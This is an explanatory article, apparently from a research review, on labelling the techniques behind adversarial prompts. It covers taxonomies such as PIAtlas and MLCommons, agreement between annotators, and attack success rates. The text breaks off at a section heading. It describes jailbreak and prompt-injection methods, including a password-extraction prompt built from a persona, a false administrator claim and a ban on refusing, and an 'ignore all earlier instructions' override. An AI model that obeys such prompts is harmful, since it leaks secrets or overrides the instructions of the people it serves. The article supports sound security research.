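# How reliably people can label the technique behind an adversarial prompt

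## What a technique label is and what it is used for

A technique label is a short name, such as "role play" or "encoding", that a researcher attaches to an adversarial prompt to record how the prompt works. These prompts target large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. Security researchers collect thousands of them, sort them by technique and report how often each technique succeeds.

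### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with a violent crime. A prompt injection is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. The attacker may type that text directly or plant it in an email, web page or document that the model reads while working. Researchers call the second method indirect injection. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, published the third version of its list of risks in language-model applications. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, despite a fairly low number of recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

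*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that introduces a classification named PIAtlas, points out that a prompt counts as a jailbreak because of its aim and as an injection because of how it works. For example, getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, even though no safety training stood in the way. Coaxing forbidden content out of a bare model is a jailbreak, but with no application around the model, there are no instructions to override. Many attacks are both jailbreaks and injections.

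Papers still differ in how they use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), written for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, treats jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) uses the two terms almost interchangeably, and its worked example of a jailbreak is a user who gets an English-to-Spanish translator to answer in Hindi. The choice of definition affects what goes into a dataset. Damianakis and Psounis pooled twenty public collections of injections and found that 20 of the 24 templates in one of them, Agent-SafetyBench, were jailbreaks by their definition.

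### Technique, goal, delivery and search method

An adversarial prompt's technique is the way it gets the model to comply. Published labels often mix technique with other properties of the attack, including its goal, delivery and search method. The goal is what the attacker wants, for example leaked information or a particular type of harmful content. Delivery is how the text reaches the model, such as through a typed message, a web page, an image or a conversation over several turns. The search method is how the attacker found the wording, whether by hand or with an algorithm.

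Technique and goal vary independently. Rao and colleagues call them "orthogonal dimensions", because an attacker can cause the same harm with different techniques and use the same technique to cause different harms. In their catalogue, for example, attackers tell an application to ignore all earlier instructions to make it print its hidden prompt, print a taunt, or stop answering altogether. A label such as "prompt leaking" therefore identifies the attacker's goal but not the technique.

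Technique is harder to distinguish from delivery. Damianakis and Psounis classify an instruction hidden in an HTML comment, a part of a web page that browsers do not display, as delivery because the comment hides the text only from human readers. They classify invisible characters that reach the model's input as obfuscation, which is a technique.

Labels can also confuse a search method with the prompt text it produces. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an algorithm that uses a model's internal gradients to find a string of odd-looking characters that weakens refusals when an attacker appends it to a request. The name refers to the search, not to the string the model receives. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) classify GCG as an attack generation method and its output as obfuscation. They also found the algorithm under 29 different names across 376 papers.

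Other studies do not separate these things. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme with five types of jailbreak for its test set: manual, optimization-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn. A persona prompt written by hand and spread over several turns would fit both "manual" and "multi-turn", but neither label would show that it used a persona. The problem is common. Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found that 709 of them, nearly half, described something other than how the attack text was built.

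### One prompt, several defensible labels

Suppose a company's assistant holds a made-up password and has been told to keep it secret. The security company Lakera runs a game like this, Gandalf, in which players try to get a password out of an AI agent. A player sends a message that plainly asks for the password, but also gives the assistant a fictional character to play, states in ordinary prose that the writer is the system's administrator, and forbids the assistant to refuse.

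Most features of this prompt are easy to classify, but its technique is harder to name. The goal is to leak information, the delivery is a typed message, and the player found the wording by hand. The prompt is an injection because it overrides the application's instructions. It is not a jailbreak in the sense above, since no safety training protects a made-up password.

Damianakis and Psounis allow several labels on one prompt, and their rules give each layer its own label. A persona given to the model is Scenario Framing, a human's claim to a role is Social Engineering, and a ban on refusing is Output Coercion. The bare command to hand over the password is Instruction Manipulation, a label that applies to 99% of the benchmark templates in their sample. Small edits to the prompt would change its labels. If the player had claimed authority through a fake system tag, that layer would be Structural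 Spoofing. If the player had argued against refusing instead of forbidding it, that layer would also be Social Engineering.

The MLCommons scheme permits exactly one label, for the dominant technique. It covers only jailbreaks, so this example assumes the same wording around a request that a model would refuse. Role play is a natural choice because the character frames the whole message. An annotator who thinks the flat order contributes most to the attack could choose direct override. An annotator could also justify leaving the prompt out, because Maple and colleagues exclude prompts in which no single technique clearly dominates.

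Other schemes divide techniques differently. Rao and colleagues sort them by linguistic level, classing role play as "pragmatic" because it depends on context and refusal suppression as "semantic" because it depends on literal meaning. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families, and impersonation, persuasion and privilege escalation all seem to fit the prompt. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the weakness in training that they exploit. One of its labels, "competing objectives", could cover all three layers of the prompt, since each pits the model's tendency to follow instructions against its restrictions. An annotator who saw a second weakness being exploited would choose "mixed attacks" instead.

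Annotators can give any of these answers without misreading the prompt. Two who write "role play" and "authority claim" may agree about every sentence in it and differ only over which part matters most. They can't settle that from the text alone. They would have to remove one part at a time and see when the model stopped complying, and the result might well be different for another model.

### How annotators arrive at a label

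An annotator is a person who assigns labels, though language models now often do this too. Annotators work from a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for applying it. In a careful project, at least two annotators label the same items independently so that researchers can measure how often they agree. When they disagree, a third annotator or a discussion settles the label, a step called adjudication. Some prompts don't need annotators because whoever made them recorded the technique at the time.

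A good codebook explains how to apply each label. For the MLCommons scheme, Maple and colleagues wrote a definition of every category and one deciding cue for every branch. For each of the narrowest categories, they also listed signs that a prompt does or does not belong there, with at least one real example. Damianakis and Psounis set the order in which annotators check a prompt. Annotators first decode any hidden text, because the other tests need the decoded instruction. They then look for imitated system formatting, constraints on the response, personas, and reasons to comply, and examine the instruction itself last. Each test concerns the prompt's text, so annotators don't have to guess what the attacker intended.

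Damianakis and Psounis had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, apply these rules to 8,663 attack templates and quote the words that supported each label. The first author then labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's answers. This comparison checks the model against one person but, as both authors acknowledge, does not measure whether a second person would have agreed with the first.

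Projects also differ in what they label. Iyer and colleagues labelled attacks as research papers describe them, not individual prompts. They used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 863 papers, merged these into 2,521 groups, and had a language model place 95% of the groups in a category. Each label describes a published method, and individual prompts made with that method may also contain other techniques.

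### What the labels feed

The best-known use is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compute it as

attack success rate = unsafe responses to attack prompts ÷ all evaluated responses to attack prompts

A per-technique rate is the same fraction, restricted to attempts with one technique label. The label determines which fraction an attempt enters, and it affects both the numerator and the denominator.

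For the benchmark, the MLCommons team took 264 hazardous requests and sent them to eight models with publicly downloadable weights, first in plain form and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The average hides a wide spread:

| Technique category | Unsafe responses under attack |
|---|---|
| Role play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas (the request sits inside a structured format) | 32.8% |
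| Encoding, direct override, and two kinds of small changes to the wording | 12.0% to 14.9% |

The bottom row is close to what the models produced with no attack. Role play and direct override differ by more than twenty percentage points, and an annotator could defend either label for the password prompt's wrapping. Even if every label is right, these figures need some caution because they cover eleven attacks in seven categories. A category's rate rests on one or two attacks on average, and a different role-play attack might have scored quite differently.

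Companies may come to act on such numbers. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), a report from a vendor of AI security products, proposes that organizations publish success rates by "strategy family" with every model release, and make deployment depend on whether the model has become worse at resisting the leading attack procedures.

Labels also show what a benchmark leaves out, though the result depends on the labelling scheme. Iyer and colleagues crossed four attacker targets with six techniques in a grid and found that three major benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. AgentDojo, a test of AI agents, falls under only one technique in that grid, "indirect injection". Damianakis and Psounis treat indirectness as a way of delivering an attack, so they label AgentDojo's attack templates by their wording instead, and find four of their six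 classes. Damianakis and Psounis also found no persona or other scenario framing in AgentDojo, InjecAgent or two further agent benchmarks. A defence could therefore do well on all four without being tested against this kind of framing, which is the first layer of the password prompt.

Finally, labels are used in training and defence. Damianakis and Psounis plan to generate attacks class by class, so that developers can train models on every technique rather than mainly on those most common in public datasets. They also match each class with a type of countermeasure. They pair personas with limits on the roles a model may adopt, claims of authority with a check outside the prompt, and bans on refusing with a filter on the model's output. A team that labelled the password prompt only as role play might restrict personas but fail to check the false claim to be an administrator.

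### Judging whether the attack worked

People label a technique by reading the prompt and judge whether the attack succeeded by reading the model's response, and the two tasks are prone to different errors. If the assistant in the example stays in character and supplies a made-up password, the player's technique is the same, but whether the attack succeeded depends on the criterion for success.

Researchers have not agreed on how to decide whether an attack succeeded. Huang and colleagues compared seven jailbreak studies and found that some look for stock refusal phrases, others check whether the response answers the question, and others score its harmfulness or check it against a company's policy. If a model responds to an attack with an invented password, the attack would count as a success under a search for refusals but not under a test of whether the real password leaked. Rao and colleagues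 record the attacker's intent and the actual effect separately, so a prompt meant to leak information can count as a successful attack even if its effect is not the one intended.

Even with a fixed criterion, judges make mistakes. The MLCommons benchmark used a group of language models as its judge and compared their verdicts with human labels on a calibration set. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large batch, regardless of how many responses were unsafe, yet the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. These error rates therefore can't hold across the whole benchmark, and nobody can use them directly to correct the published rates. The calibration set may have had a larger share of difficult responses.

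Judging errors may also depend on the technique. Encoding attacks can produce encoded responses, which a judge must decode before scoring. Maple and colleagues dropped the content framing and deception category from their results because of a limitation in the judge. They also warn that the rate for encoding may be low partly because some models could not decode the request and so answered harmlessly.

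## Labels recorded by the prompt's maker and labels inferred from the text

A technique label is explicit when whoever made the prompt recorded the technique. An automated attack tool may store the instruction it gave its text generator, such as "write a prompt that uses role play", or a human attacker may report what they did. Otherwise, an annotator reads the finished prompt and decides which techniques it contains, which gives an inferred label.

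The sources can disagree even when nobody makes a mistake. The password prompt from the previous section combined a fictional character, a claim to be the administrator and a ban on refusing. A tool instructed to produce only an authority claim might have added the other two techniques, and its record would still say "authority claim". A player who wrote the same message might report "role play", because they started with the character. An annotator using a multi-label scheme would list all three techniques.

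| Source | What it records | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generation recipe | The technique that the tool asked for | The generator writes something else or adds other techniques |
| Attacker's report | What the attacker believes they did | The attacker misremembers, misjudges what worked or uses private terms |
| Annotator's reading | What a reader finds in the text | The reader misses a technique or guesses at intent |

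### Recipes and the text that results

Recipe labels take no extra work to produce, since the tool already has the instruction. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) checked in *AUTOPI* how well such labels match the finished text. AutoPI is a tool for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It uses the PIAtlas classification, whose six classes divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each test scenario, AutoPI prompts a language model to write an injection for one sub-technique at a time, giving it a definition and at most one example. That sub-technique is the injection's recipe label.

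Damianakis and Psounis then relabelled the successful injections from the text alone. They sent each text, without its recipe, to Claude Opus 5.5 in three separate calls. In each call, they supplied the definitions and asked for every sub-technique present, with a quotation as evidence. They kept a label if at least two calls returned it. They counted votes separately at each level of the classification, so if all three calls returned different sub-techniques of the same technique, the text received the technique label but no sub-technique label.

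The comparison with the recipes covers 132 AgentDojo scenarios in which one of these injections succeeded against the model Qwen3.6-35B. (The match with the number of sub-techniques is a coincidence.)

| Level | Successes that carried the intended label | Agreement between calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-technique | 97 of 132 (73%) | 0.84 |
| Technique | 103 of 132 (78%) | 0.90 |
| Class | 112 of 132 (85%) | 0.96 |

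The agreement figures come from a larger set of 2,485 texts, which includes injections from other attack tools. They are averages of the Jaccard index, which for two calls is

Jaccard index = labels that both calls gave ÷ labels that at least one call gave

If one call lists three sub-techniques and another lists two of the same three, the index is 2/3, or 0.67. High values here show that Claude labels consistently, but the labels could still be wrong, because three calls to the same model may misread a prompt in the same way.

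The 73% is also lenient, because a successful injection counts as a match if the intended sub-technique appears anywhere among its labels, and these injections received 2.1 sub-technique labels on average. Even a text that follows its recipe often contains a technique that was not in the recipe. Someone relying only on the recipe would miss the added technique and might credit the intended one with a success that the added one caused.

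The labels for the remaining 35 successes did not include the intended sub-technique. In 20 of them, the labels did not include the right class. Another nine had the right class but not the right technique, and six had the right technique but not the right sub-technique. In some of those six, the calls may have split between neighbouring sub-techniques.

A mismatch has two possible causes. The generator may have failed to carry out the recipe, or it may have succeeded and the annotator missed the result. Leaving aside accidental matches,

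share that match = share of texts that carry out the recipe × share of those that the annotator detects

The figure would be 73% whether the generator followed 73% of its recipes and the annotator missed nothing, or the generator followed every recipe and the annotator found 73% of the techniques present.

A calibration test gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from failed generation. Damianakis and Psounis ran pilot calls on 64 texts, and one author judged the 120 labels on which those calls disagreed, without seeing which call had given which label. Measured against the resulting reference labels, 89% of the sub-technique labels that a single call gave were right (precision), and it found 87% of the labels it should have found (recall). If the three-call vote also finds 87%, the generator carried out its recipe in about 84% of the successes (0.73 ÷ 0.87). Failed generation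 would then account for a little more than half of the gap.

That estimate depends on a recall figure that may be too high. The author judged only disputed labels, so the reference would also lack any technique that every pilot call missed. Damianakis and Psounis also used the same 64 texts to choose the annotator's settings. People could better separate the two causes by reading the 35 mismatched texts alongside the recipe and deciding whether the generator had followed it.

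The comparison leaves out failed attacks, so 73% is also not the rate at which the generator follows instructions in general. Injections that stray from their recipe will be overrepresented among the successes if they succeed more often than faithful ones, and underrepresented if they succeed less often.

The model provider's safety filter stopped 384 of the 7,455 labelling calls (5.2%), and Damianakis and Psounis did not retry them. They assigned no label to the 119 texts with fewer than two completed calls and excluded them. The exclusions were uneven. On AgentDojo with the Qwen model, they removed 10% of one competing attack tool's successful scenarios and 5% of another's, but at most three scenarios in any other run. If the filter blocks some techniques more than others, the missing labels can bias per-technique success rates.

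A tool can also check each new prompt and try again if the inferred label doesn't match the intended one. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, asked a model to rewrite 40 injection test cases so that each had three specified properties. An automated annotator checked the results and accepted 35 rewrites on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts. This process makes the inferred labels match the specified properties, but the generator and the annotator worked from the same definitions and decision rules, so a rewrite that reflects a shared misunderstanding would pass. Every retry also gives the annotator another chance to accept a bad case.

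### Attackers' reports of their own techniques

The person who writes an adversarial prompt knows things that annotators can't see, such as what they were trying to do. Competitions can collect this knowledge on a large scale. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a 2023 competition that targeted image generators. Participants looked for harmless-seeming prompts that produced unsafe images, then selected the attack modes they had used from a short list. One mode was visual similarity, such as asking for ketchup to get something that looks like blood. Five professional raters then saw each prompt with its image and judged which modes had been used. Both participants and raters could choose more than one mode.

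| Attack mode | Reported by the submitter | Chosen by at least one rater | Chosen by at least two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concrete attack | 754 | 1,224 | 664 |
| Sensitive terms | 360 | 694 | 396 |
| Visual similarity | 210 | 290 | 124 |
| Unsafe combination of safe concepts | 164 | 47 | 9 |
| Coded language or symbols | 147 | 739 | 456 |
| Other | 88 | 844 | 621 |

These are totals for about 1,500 submissions, so submitters and raters could report similar numbers while labelling different prompts, but a large difference means they disagreed. Submitters reported 164 unsafe combinations, while only 47 submissions received that label from any rater. At least 117 of the submitters' labels therefore had no support from any of the five people who checked them. Conversely, two or more raters saw coded language in roughly 300 more submissions than submitters did.

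When a submitter and a rater disagree about the technique, either may be right. A submitter who deliberately combined two innocent ideas knows that the combination was the point, whereas a rater may notice only that one of the words is sensitive. But a submitter can also use coded language without thinking of it as a technique. Half of the submissions carried the label "no concrete attack", which the form explained as meaning it was unclear why the failure happened. That label reflects the submitter's uncertainty, so the prompt may still contain a technique that a reader could name.

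The competition's rules may also have affected the reports, because participants could earn a bonus for the variety of attack modes they reported. One participant supplied 566 of the submissions, over a third of the total, so that person's habits strongly affect the submitters' counts. The list of options also left out two groups of strategies that the researchers found in the free-text answers: wordplay, and prompts that exploited a model's poor knowledge of a religion, culture or history.

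Interviews can provide more information than a form. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for work or for fun (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each interviewee to suggest others. They also asked interviewees to share their screens and demonstrate an attack, because concrete examples made the conversations more productive.

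Their interviewees had no common vocabulary. Asked what they called the activity, six said "prompt engineering", four said "red teaming", four said "prompt injection" and only two said "jailbreaking". The journal version, *Summon a demon and bind it*, reports at least 18 other terms that came up once each, including "alchemy" and "scrying". If people differ this much over the name of the whole activity, their names for individual techniques will need to be matched to a common set of terms before anyone can count them.

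Many interviewees also did not claim to know why their prompts worked. One compared the techniques to "powders and potions" with unknown contents, and described the work as throwing things at a wall to see what stuck. Someone working this way can list what they tried, but can't reliably say which part of a prompt made the model comply. Most kept no organized record of their prompts or the model's responses, so a report weeks later would depend on memory.

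The published list of techniques is therefore partly the researchers' work. They grouped 190 interview passages tagged as strategies and 134 tagged as tools into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Most of the technique names come from the interviewees, but the researchers named the strategies and the broader categories. 0din's *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, adopts the same structure of categories, strategies and techniques, and describes a strategy as a high-level plan that guides the attacker's actions. Someone who has only the prompt must infer that plan, because they can't ask the attacker about it as an interviewer can.

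Prompt texts and interviews lead to broadly similar categories. Liu and colleagues had earlier sorted 78 prompts from a jailbreak website into ten patterns, which Inie and colleagues consider comparable to the ones they drew from interviews. This is encouraging for coarse categories, but it does not show that a reader and an attacker would choose the same category for a given prompt. Testing that would require both to label the same prompts.

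Few projects collect the information needed for that test. In *Battle Ground* (2023), researchers labelled the actions of players in a hacking contest using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques. They did not record what players intended, which they list as a limitation. Interviews, or asking players to think aloud, would have let them validate the labels. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) collected some of this information by asking attackers to describe their intent and rate their own success. Three reviewers later re-rated the success of a sample of the attacks, because self-ratings are subjective and can vary with the attacker's background and the type of attack. Attackers' reports of their own technique are likely to need a similar check.

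### What a reader cannot recover

Some explicit labels describe techniques that can't be seen in the prompt itself. The interviewees' techniques included asking for a new response to the same prompt, starting a fresh conversation, and raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. An annotator would need the full session log to label these.

Labels that name a search method have the same problem. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients during its search, but the model under attack receives only the final string of characters. Another algorithm could find a similar string by testing random changes, and a person could copy one from a published paper. An annotator can see that a prompt contains a meaningless sequence of characters, which PIAtlas calls a "non-semantic sequence", but would need to know where the sequence came from to label it "GCG".

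Automated searches don't always produce strange text. AutoDojo, one of the attack tools that Damianakis and Psounis tested for comparison, optimizes the wording of its injections. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 it succeeded in four scenarios, each time with the same text, which stated only the attacker's goal. All three labelling calls classified it as a plain command. A person could have typed it on the first try, so even a careful annotator couldn't identify the method from the text.

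For this reason, a dataset that uses search methods as categories has to take those labels from its records. An annotator asked to reproduce them from the text will tend to match familiar examples, labelling odd characters as gradient search and fluent prose as human writing. Agreement with the records would then depend on which tools produced the test set, and could fall sharply when a new tool generates fluent attacks, even if the annotator reads just as well as before.

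Intent is harder to classify as recoverable or not, because people often state their purpose in a prompt but sometimes leave it out. For example, the "distraction" technique from the interviews uses an unrelated task to draw attention away from the real request. A request to translate a paragraph looks the same whether the writer wants the translation or is using it as a distraction.

Research on emotions gives some idea of how inaccurate readers' guesses can be. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts using 27 emotions and a neutral option. Six other people then labelled each post. Three of them shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

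The readers' labels matched the authors' own poorly. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. F1, which combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1, averaged 0.32 for readers who resembled the author, 0.28 for those who did not, and 0.40 for the models. The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions that authors reported, though their labels were right no more often than those of the readers who resembled the author.

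The language models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, but their labels were still far from matching the writers' own. Annotators can therefore agree with one another and still be wrong about what a writer meant. Techniques should usually be easier to label than emotions, because an encoded message or an assigned persona is visible in the text and an emotion may not be. The emotion results matter most for technique categories whose definitions depend on the attacker's purpose.

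### Labels that depend on the user's task

Other labels depend on facts about the situation. In the password example, an annotator can see that the writer claims to be the administrator, but has to know who the writer is to call the claim false.

Chang and colleagues designed their classification of indirect injections around this problem, so they label the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that processes it. Suppose a document contains a sentence asking the reader to send a completed report to an address. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. But if the user only wanted a summary, an agent that sends the report has followed an injected instruction.

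The user's task can also change an injection's category. An instruction to misstate the total on an invoice is "on-topic" if the user asked for a summary of that invoice, but "off-topic" if the user asked about tomorrow's meetings. The classification has nine dimensions with two categories each, and a reader can judge only some of these dimensions from the injected text.

| Dimension | What it asks | Information needed besides the injected text | How the automated annotator decides |
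|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | Does the system trust the source? | The system's trust policy | Not included |
| Fragmentation | Does the attack span several inputs? | None | Fixed rule |
| Presentation visibility | Can the user see the instruction? | What the user's screen shows | Language model |
| Instruction interpretability | Can a reader understand it without decoding? | The reader's assumed background | Fixed rule |
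| Conditionality | Does the attack wait for a condition? | None | Language model |
| Agent state modification | Does it aim to change what the agent retains? | What the agent can retain | Language model |
| Topic relation | Does it concern the subject of the user's task? | The user's task | Language model |
| Intended effect | Does it change the agent's actions, or only their content? | The user's task and the available actions | Language model |
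| Original-task completion | Does the attacker want the user's task finished? | The user's task | Language model |

Most of these dimensions concern delivery, the attacker's goal or the system rather than technique, but they still offer a way to test whether labels become less reliable when they depend on context. Chang and colleagues compared their automated annotator with human reference labels for 1,049 instances from three benchmarks: 949 from AgentDojo, 95 from IPIArena and five from Trojan Hippo. They ran the annotator with four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.6-Terra.

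At first sight, labels that depend on context seem harder to assign. Accuracy was perfect for fragmentation and instruction interpretability, neither of which depends on the user's task. The models differed mainly on the dimensions that needed interpretation. The three newer models generally did better than GPT-5.4-mini on topic relation and original-task completion, which both require knowing the user's task. The gap was especially large for AgentDojo's banking scenarios.

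The perfect scores, however, are weak evidence of how well the models read. For fragmentation, the software checks whether the dataset stores the attack as one piece of text or a list. For interpretability, it looks for a recorded encoding or tries to decode the text. These rules rely partly on how the dataset's makers stored the attack, so they are close to explicit labels. Chang and colleagues therefore exclude them when assessing how well the models interpret text.

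Conditionality is a fairer comparison, because a language model has to judge it but needs only the injected text. The models had trouble with it too. They varied on this dimension in the five Trojan Hippo cases, although all four were right about agent state modification, which does depend on the system. Five cases are too few to rank the dimensions. The results are consistent with context adding difficulty, but they can't separate that from the difficulty of interpretation. A direct test would give annotators the same injections with and without the user's task and compare their labels on a single dimension.

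Chang and colleagues do not report how often two people agreed on the reference labels, so a low score on a dimension could mean that the model was wrong or that people would also have disagreed. The instances are also not independent. The 560 from AgentDojo's office scenarios come from pairing 40 user tasks with a set of attack goals, so one debatable reading of a goal can recur in many pairs.

Of four worked examples of disagreement, three involve the user's task. In one, the user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the injection is an instruction to make a different payment. A model labelled this on-topic because both involve a transfer, but the reference label was off-topic because the payments serve different purposes. Another model treated an additional action as replacing the user's task, although the injection contained no instruction to abandon it. The fourth example concerns conditionality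 and needs no outside information. The injection was an instruction to act if a sum had a certain result, which it always had. The model labelled it conditional because of the "if", but the reference label was unconditional because nothing remained to be decided.

In that last case, the model and the human annotator both understood the sentence, and Chang and colleagues note that a different convention would reverse the answer. The context label also depends on convention. Their rules treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, even though both are part of planning a trip. A travel company could reasonably treat them as one topic, and some injections would then change from off-topic to on-topic with the same prompt and user task.

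## How the category scheme limits agreement

Two annotators can interpret a prompt the same way, with all the context they need, and still label it differently because the category scheme allows more than one correct answer. This happens when categories overlap, when they describe different properties of an attack, or when they are so narrow that a small difference in judgement changes the label. Prompts that combine several techniques are also hard to label consistently, and researchers disagree about whether to give them one label or several.

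### Overlapping categories

In 2023, the organizers of HackAPrompt, a global prompt-hacking competition, published a well-known early scheme. It is an ontology of 29 techniques that records which techniques are kinds or parts of others. Damianakis and Psounis, who compared it with their own PIAtlas classification, note that it is not a strict partition, so one prompt can belong in several categories.

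Suppose an attacker tries to get a translation app to write a poem by typing a row of dashes, to suggest that the translation is finished, and then asking for the poem. In the ontology, "context switching" covers moving the model to a new task, "context termination" is the kind of context switching that signals an end to the old task, and "separators" are marks that can serve as the signal. One annotator might write "context switching" and another "context termination". Both labels are right, but a program that compares them will count a disagreement.

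A simple rule can fix this kind of overlap. PIAtlas, for example, tells annotators to choose the more specific of two entries in the same class. The rule doesn't help when neither category contains the other. In a "defined dictionary" attack, the attacker gives the model a lookup table that changes the meaning of a later instruction. According to Damianakis and Psounis, such a prompt also contains worked examples, which the ontology lists separately as "few shot". The two labels describe different features of the same text, and neither is more specific.

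Other categories differ in ways that a single prompt may not show. Damianakis and Psounis match both "cognitive hacking" and "virtualization" to personas, but virtualization can also build up over several prompts. An annotator who sees only one of those prompts has little basis for choosing between the two categories.

### Categories from different axes

Nearly half of the categories in earlier schemes describe something other than how the attack text is built (see the first section). Putting them in the same list as techniques leads to disagreement when annotators have to pick a single label. Even researchers who try to avoid this mix can end up including categories that don't describe techniques.

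Maple and colleagues require every branching point in the MLCommons taxonomy to use a single criterion, and every criterion to concern how the attacker manipulates the prompt. The version they published in February 2026 has four families:

| Family | What the attacker does | Examples of narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording but keeps the meaning | Small character edits, paraphrases |
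| Encoding abuse | Encodes the request or puts it in a structured format | Base64, invisible characters, JSON wrappers |
| Overt carriers | Openly tries to override the rules or assigns a role | Simple overrides, persona role play |
| Composition and ordering | Relies on how the parts of the prompt are arranged | A benign wrapper around a harmful core, text in fragments |

The scheme's stated rule is that category membership depends "solely on the observable properties of the prompt". However, its perturbation family separates paraphrases written by hand for one prompt from paraphrases produced for reuse by automated rewriting or large-scale testing. Either process could produce the same sentence, so Damianakis and Psounis classify this distinction as partly one of search method.

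This may cause no trouble inside the benchmark, because its makers can record how they generated each attack. An outside team that applied the same categories to prompts it had collected would have to guess how each one was generated.

Asking about each axis separately means annotators don't have to choose between them. CyberSecEval, a set of security tests for language models, labels each prompt-injection case with one of 15 methods, and separately records whether the injection is direct or indirect and what type of risk it poses. With this design, an annotator can label an encoded instruction in a web page as both an encoding attack and an indirect one.

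### Too much detail

Narrow categories give annotators more chances to differ. Suppose two annotators decide independently whether each technique in a scheme is present, and they agree on 98% of these yes-or-no decisions. If the decisions are unrelated,

share of prompts with identical label sets = 0.98 ^ number of decisions

The annotators would produce identical sets for 89% of prompts with six categories but only 50% with 34, even though they are no worse at any single decision. This is only a rough guide, because real decisions are related and many techniques are plainly absent from any given prompt. But Damianakis and Psounis found a similar drop when they compared Claude's labels with the first author's. The sets were identical for 87% of prompts with PIAtlas's six classes and 56% with its 34 techniques.

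More detailed labels also leave fewer examples of each combination. The 4,663 templates that Damianakis and Psounis took from public benchmarks contain 41 combinations of classes, but 631 once techniques are included. That is an average of about seven templates per combination, too few to say much about how well most combinations work.

Merging categories raises agreement, but it can hide differences that people need to see. Persona role play and simple overrides both belong to the MLCommons family of overt carriers, so two annotators who disagree about which of them a prompt uses would still agree about the family. But a single rate for overt carriers would conceal the large gap between the benchmark's results for the two techniques. At the extreme, a classification by Wang and colleagues puts most handwritten attacks under "manual template", a label that annotators might apply very consistently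 but that doesn't identify a technique.

The right level of detail depends on the purpose. Damianakis and Psounis accept that two of their six classes, Social Engineering and Scenario Framing, could reasonably be merged. They keep them separate because giving the model a reason to comply differs from changing the situation in which it acts. A hierarchy at least lets researchers collect detailed labels and report results at a broader level, as Damianakis and Psounis do for most of their findings.

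### The case for one label

Maple and colleagues assign each prompt to exactly one leaf, the narrowest level of their hierarchy, to meet the needs of a benchmark. To publish a success rate for each technique and compare it between releases, a team must know which prompts belong to that technique, and another team using the same definitions must reach the same answer. The researchers argue that annotators agree less without a one-category rule. A prompt in several categories also makes the benchmark's coverage look broader than it is. MLCommons adds in its announcement of the taxonomy that organizations need test results they can justify to auditors and regulators.

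The team built the taxonomy to satisfy the one-leaf rule. They sorted known attacks into a draft hierarchy and flagged any that fitted more than one category or none. They first tried to solve each problem by tightening the definitions, and split or merged categories only if that failed. After each change they sorted all the attacks again. They stopped when every attack had exactly one place and no category served as a catch-all.

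This procedure can reveal many ambiguities before annotators encounter them. But it shows only that the designers could find one place for each attack. Other annotators might choose a different place, even if a rule limits them to one leaf per attack.

Annotators must pick a prompt's dominant technique, which Maple and colleagues also describe as the primary mechanism that gets unsafe intent past the model's safeguards. This is difficult because annotators can't identify that mechanism just by reading the prompt. Two people may therefore judge by different criteria, such as which technique takes up the most text or which one they have seen succeed before.

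Maple and colleagues leave out prompts with no dominant technique, which reduces the problem. But this also removes the prompts annotators are most likely to disagree on, so agreement on the rest will probably overstate how well people could label attacks in practice.

A single-label scheme can also give a common combination its own category. MLCommons has one for "DAN-style composites", named after the "Do Anything Now" persona, which covers personas that come with their own system of rules. This preserves the combination, but a scheme can't have a category for every one, since even six classes allow 63 combinations, counting each class on its own. CyberSecEval instead has a "mixed techniques" category, which shows that a prompt combines techniques but not which ones.

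Maple and colleagues scored eight earlier prompt classifications against six requirements, including the one-leaf rule. None met more than three, while the MLCommons taxonomy met all six. The earlier schemes therefore did not suit this team's kind of benchmark, but the comparison is weak evidence that they were worse in general, because the team chose the requirements for its own purpose.

### The case for several labels

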